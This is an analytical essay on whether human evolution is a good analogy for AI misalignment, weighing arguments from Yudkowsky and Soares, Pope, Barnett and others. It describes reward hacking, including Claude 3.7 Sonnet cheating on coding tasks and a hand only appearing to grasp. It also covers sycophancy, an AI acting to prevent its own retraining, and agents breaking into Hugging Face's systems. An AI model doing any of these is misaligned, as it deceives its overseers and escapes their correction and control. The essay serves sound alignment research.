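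I think the defenders are right about moths. Soot changed b(x), the gain from being dark, but selection sorted moths by their average return W both before and after. The critics are right that this process gave no animal a wish for fitness, but Tooby and Cosmides said the same and the defenders don't dispute it. The contrast with AI is also less sharp than the critics suggest. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on a weighted mixture of reward signals and changed the mixture between versions, so what its training favoured changed too.

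### Old drives and new results

Contraception is supposed to be the clearest example of human behaviour diverging from reproductive fitness. The same critics answer that people limited their families long before the pill. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about one child in five, and anthropologists counted 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have far fewer of them than neighbouring farmers, who can put children to work. On this view, evolution gave people several desires, including for sex, for children and for looking after children, and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. People still have all of these desires, they argue. In a 2022 study, 78 per cent of those polled had children or wanted them.

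The forager example gives the critics only limited support. A mother who can carry only one small child may raise more children to adulthood by not keeping two at once, so her restraint can serve fitness. A couple in a rich country who stop at one child could usually raise more.

Defenders of the analogy agree that human drives have lasted, but say this supports their argument, because the drives stayed the same while their effect on reproduction changed. They add that general drives can lead to unprecedented actions. The people who eradicated smallpox acted from old motives (fear of death, curiosity and concern for others), but did something nobody in the ancient world could have attempted. Critics reply that ancient people would have understood and welcomed this work, and that we could be content with an AI whose drives carried over to new circumstances as well as ours did.

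Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the desire for children in *A lot of people want kids*, another supplement to their book. They note that sperm banks pay their donors instead of charging them, and that most tyrants did not use their power to have thousands of children. They imagine a treatment that prevents every illness by replacing all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery, without changing the child's personality. They expect parents to welcome it once it had proved safe and cheap, which would mean that parents care about children and hardly at all about genes.

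Their guess about parents is plausible, but it can also be reassuring. In the imagined case the children do very well, and the only things lost are genes that nobody was trying to protect. If an AI cared about people as parents care about children, people would have little to complain about. The worry holds only if human welfare corresponds to the genes in this comparison, as Yudkowsky and Soares think it does. They expect an AI that had learned some version of friendliness to invent things that relate to real friendliness as birth control relates to fitness, and to pursue those instead.

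### Failure or lag

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues instead that humans are an enormous success when judged by the number of copies of their genes. The human population has grown from a few million when farming began to more than eight billion now, so human inventiveness has so far multiplied what selection favours.

Both readings can be correct, because they concern different periods. The population grew mainly because fewer children died, and the drives to feed, protect and heal children served fitness better as medicine improved. The fall in births is more recent. About 2.1 children per woman would hold the population steady. If each woman has 1.4, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before, and after five generations 13 per cent is left. Nobody knows whether low birth rates will last that long. A comment under *The Evolution Argument Sucks* takes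 the middle view that people are much better than chance at producing babies but much worse than they could be. The commenter would call an AI misaligned if it had the same relation to its training signal, but thinks the human case can be interpreted either way.

Selection may also be correcting the error. Before contraception, a desire for sex was enough to produce pregnancies. Now people who want children for their own sake leave more of them, and if that desire runs in families it should spread. Suppose that it passes unchanged from parent to child and that people who have it leave one and a half times as many children. By the arithmetic used earlier for escaping a trap, it would take

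ln(99) / ln(1.5) ≈ 11 generations

to go from 1 per cent of the population to half, or about 300 years. If a fifth of people had it already, it would take three or four generations. Real desires pass less faithfully from parent to child, so the true figure would be longer. Genes linked to having more children are still spreading in Britain, as the study of polygenic scores found, so selection has not stopped.

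The correction also requires conditions to stay stable for centuries, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to keep inventing ways to satisfy their desires without reproducing. If invention continues at its present pace, the lag could last indefinitely.

Natural selection corrects evolutionary mismatches slowly, whereas retraining an AI system takes weeks or months. This difference favours optimists about AI. But a system that could foresee its own retraining might act to prevent it, while an individual can do nothing about selection, which works through the number of descendants.

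### Where a taste for ice cream comes from

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that the analogy compares the wrong processes. He is responding to the claim that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun the training that had kept its behaviour acceptable, as human civilization outran natural selection. He compares evolution with learning during a single lifetime, and argues that the sudden growth in human abilities happened for reasons specific to evolution.

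On this account, natural selection built the brain's reward system, and a person's own experience is the training. When someone eats ice cream, the reward system responds and the person learns to want more. Ancestral humans had no ice cream, but it is part of the training of anyone who learns to like it. The learning worked as designed, so Pope and those who agree with him see no misgeneralized goal to explain.

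Defenders of the evolution analogy reply that this objection only changes where the fault lies. Every food that human ancestors met was consistent with two reward systems, one that responds to nourishing food and one that responds to sugar and fat, so selection could not favor one over the other. The two systems would respond differently to ice cream, which those ancestors never met.

With Pope's correction, the example looks less like the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, and more like a language model that exploits a reward model. Taste corresponds to the reward model, with scoring fixed in advance, and cooks and food companies search for foods that score highly. The correction therefore removes the warning about the first kind of failure but leaves the warning about the second, which experiments on reward models have already confirmed.

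Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, takes a position between the two sides in his answer to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), a question on LessWrong. He thinks evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, by searching over the brain's layout and reward function, and that this algorithm then runs during each lifetime. He contrasts this with the views of Steven Pinker and of Tooby and Cosmides, who give lifetime learning less importance, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to them. Part of the dispute about AI is therefore an older dispute in psychology. The animal cases do not settle it, since a stickleback that has never seen another fish attacks the right model fish, while gull chicks change what they peck within days.

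Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, make the same objection on engineering grounds in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Modern networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score and then adjusts them all. Natural selection, they point out, can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network, and say that surprises in the resulting network reveal little about networks that developers train directly. They consider learning in the brain a closer parallel because it adjusts the connections themselves. Through this kind of learning, someone who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

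That example is less reassuring than intended. Medieval merchants grew up under a ban on charging interest, and some of them devised contracts that earned it under another name. Upbringing may predict what people say they believe better than it predicts what they do when they could make money.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent differ but draw the opposite lesson. They note in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that the human genome has about 3 billion letters, or some 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about a thousand times as much space at two bytes each. They argue that selection had little room for instructions on social behavior, so the simplest way to make people seem like good friends was to make them good friends. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of conversational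 patterns, so it can produce a model that talks like a friend without being friendly.

Barnett and his co-authors argue from the precision of training, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the capacity of networks. Both claims can be true, because a network can match its training data very closely and still have many ways to behave outside them. Experiments on networks are needed to determine which matters more. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise caution with biological analogies, which they think are useful only when specific and narrow.

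### What developers can do that selection cannot

Unlike natural selection, developers have some foresight. Pope makes this point in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Evolution could not select against a desire for ice cream because there was no ice cream, but developers can penalize a system for doing what they don't want. They can also include a situation they are worried about in the training data before it occurs.

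*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses this difference to compare training with breeding instead. Breeders choose both the animals and their surroundings, as developers choose both the rewards and the training tasks. The essay argues that dogs turned out well. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond strongly to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people without provocation. The essay also considers how this could go wrong if dogs were superintelligent, since they might replace humans with owners who would love them and play with them more than any person could.

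Breeding also has more ordinary failures. Breeders who selected pugs for flat, babyish faces got dogs that struggle to breathe, and they kept selecting for those faces even though they could see the breathing problems.

Training may have an advantage over breeding and evolution because it can try to link a model's behaviour to concepts the model already has. A modern language model can define fitness and describe what people want from a companion animal, whereas no dog's genome contains the concept of a good companion, and people took thousands of years to arrive at the concept of fitness. *Selective breeding* notes that a model may understand a value without following it. It also mentions emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour changes a model's conduct in unrelated situations. People do not usually change so much after a few rewards, so the comparison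 with human learning also has limits.

The essay's claim that developers have complete control over the reward is too strong. They control it fully only where they can check the result. Where they rely on human judges, they reward whatever the judges approve of, and a robotic hand once earned approval by only appearing to grasp a ball. The argument for including new situations in training is stronger. Adding a few levels with a moved coin helped in CoinRun, but the researchers knew which situation to add.

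Yudkowsky and Soares mainly answer that developers can correct an AI only while it is too weak to stop them, and that what they learn in that period has to hold afterwards without a further attempt. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* adds that training an AI to act in a certain way while it is young has little bearing on what it pursues once it matures. Barnett and colleagues doubt that a sharp line separates the two periods. They observe that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where developers can still see problems and fix them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

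The main question is how long that middle range lasts and how visible its problems are. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, people could investigate what the agents had done and why, as Barnett's argument requires, but nobody corrected the agents before they left their test. The incident is evidence that serious failures can come early enough to study, but it does not show that the fixes will last as systems become more capable.

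### Novelty that agents make for themselves

People made the bottles that attract beetles and the road that attracts mayflies, but they also invented ice cream, which attracts people themselves. This ability to create one's own supernormal stimuli may be the most useful part of the analogy for thinking about capable AI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares argues that the gap between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them was small until technology let people make fast food, Oreos and Doritos. He expects a similar gap in AI systems to look harmless at first and widen once they can build what they want.

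A calculation shows why an agent's ability should matter. Suppose that one option in 10,000 satisfies the proxy better than any ordinary option but is bad by the original criterion, and that the agent always takes the option that scores best on the proxy. An agent that can find only 10 options will pick a bad one 0.1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 options the figure rises to 9.5 per cent, and with 100,000 to 99.995 per cent, even though the agent's preferences stay the same. Best-of-n sampling against a reward model works in the same way, except that here the agent generates the options itself.

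Ordinary testing can easily miss this. A developer who tries the agent on 100 randomly chosen options has about a 1 per cent chance of meeting a bad one, but an agent that can search widely will find one nearly every time. Barnett and colleagues cite the millions of people who use AI systems every day in situations absent from the training data, mostly without trouble. That is good evidence about how the systems handle unfamiliar situations that users bring to them, but weaker evidence about how an agent handles unfamiliar options that it seeks out because they score well.

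Competition between companies can produce supernormal stimuli even without a single clever agent. In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky guessed that a company whose video game was 5 per cent more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. By then, at least three people had died after playing for days without rest. Companies have a stronger incentive to make a candy bar tastier than to make it healthier, because nobody can taste healthiness. Self-control evolved to cope with weaker temptations, but people can also use foresight to avoid a stimulus altogether. One commenter under the essay had never bought World of Warcraft, an online game, because he expected to become addicted to it. An AI that knew its own proxies were unreliable might be similarly careful if it cared about what they used to track.

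Training also differs from human history in its timing. People became able to make new foods within a few hundred generations, too few for selection to remove the liking for them. Developers can keep training an agent as its abilities grow, so the reward may still correct its behavior in the situations its new skills create. The tree-chopping agent continued to train in this way and eventually learned to leave some trees standing, except in the version where the trees could die out for good.

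### Proving too much, or nothing testable

Hanson thinks the book's argument proves too much. If nobody can predict what a changed mind will want, and powerful minds with unpredictable wants kill the weak, then our own descendants would be a threat too. By this reasoning, if we divide any future population into a small "us" and a large "them", we should prevent "them" from existing. Some people objected that AI will change faster. He answered that human culture also changes values quickly, and that he saw no reason to measure time by the clock rather than by how much the creatures involved experience.

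In a reply under Hanson's review, a reader uses a car engine as an analogy. Most random changes to an engine's blueprint would ruin it, but engineers can improve it by making changes on purpose. Similarly, the reader argues, descendants will keep what we value if people who value it deliberately pass it on. This answers the charge that any change at all is fatal. But developers also try to pass on values deliberately, so the remaining disagreement is about how well training does this. Hanson seems right to doubt that training tells us nothing in advance. Brown and Young could usually predict which unfamiliar object their agents would choose, though only after measuring many other choices by the same agents.

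Barnett and colleagues make nearly the reverse complaint, that the theory is compatible with any result and so cannot fail a test. They object to the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares offer for "alien" drives, which includes Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks and ChatGPT becoming sycophantic. Cheating and flattery, they say, are human behaviours. That is true, but it matters more for the word "alien" than for the analogy with evolution, since eating too much ice cream is human behaviour too. The analogy depends on whether the behaviour has stopped serving the purpose of the training, as ChatGPT's sycophancy had.

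*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces the essay with replies between the paragraphs from a critic who signs as S.K. The critic calls Yudkowsky's fondness for metaphor an unfortunate quirk that makes his arguments less persuasive but no less relevant. Barnett's complaint is more serious than a complaint about style where the book's predictions apply only to systems nobody has built. The weaker claim, that a system can score well in training and then follow a proxy elsewhere, is easy to test, and CoinRun and the multiple-choice experiments confirmed it.

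In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about these arguments, a character named Doomimir offers human evolution as empirical evidence for his pessimism. His opponent, Simplicia, had hoped for research on how training algorithms behave. Other critics say that, as far as they know, the analogy has never predicted anything else about those algorithms, such as which of two common versions of gradient descent will work better. This counts against it as a general theory of training, but not necessarily as a model of proxy failure. The multiple-choice experiments are a harder case, because the human taste for ice cream gives no way to predict which models would learn to choose A and which would keep solving the problems.
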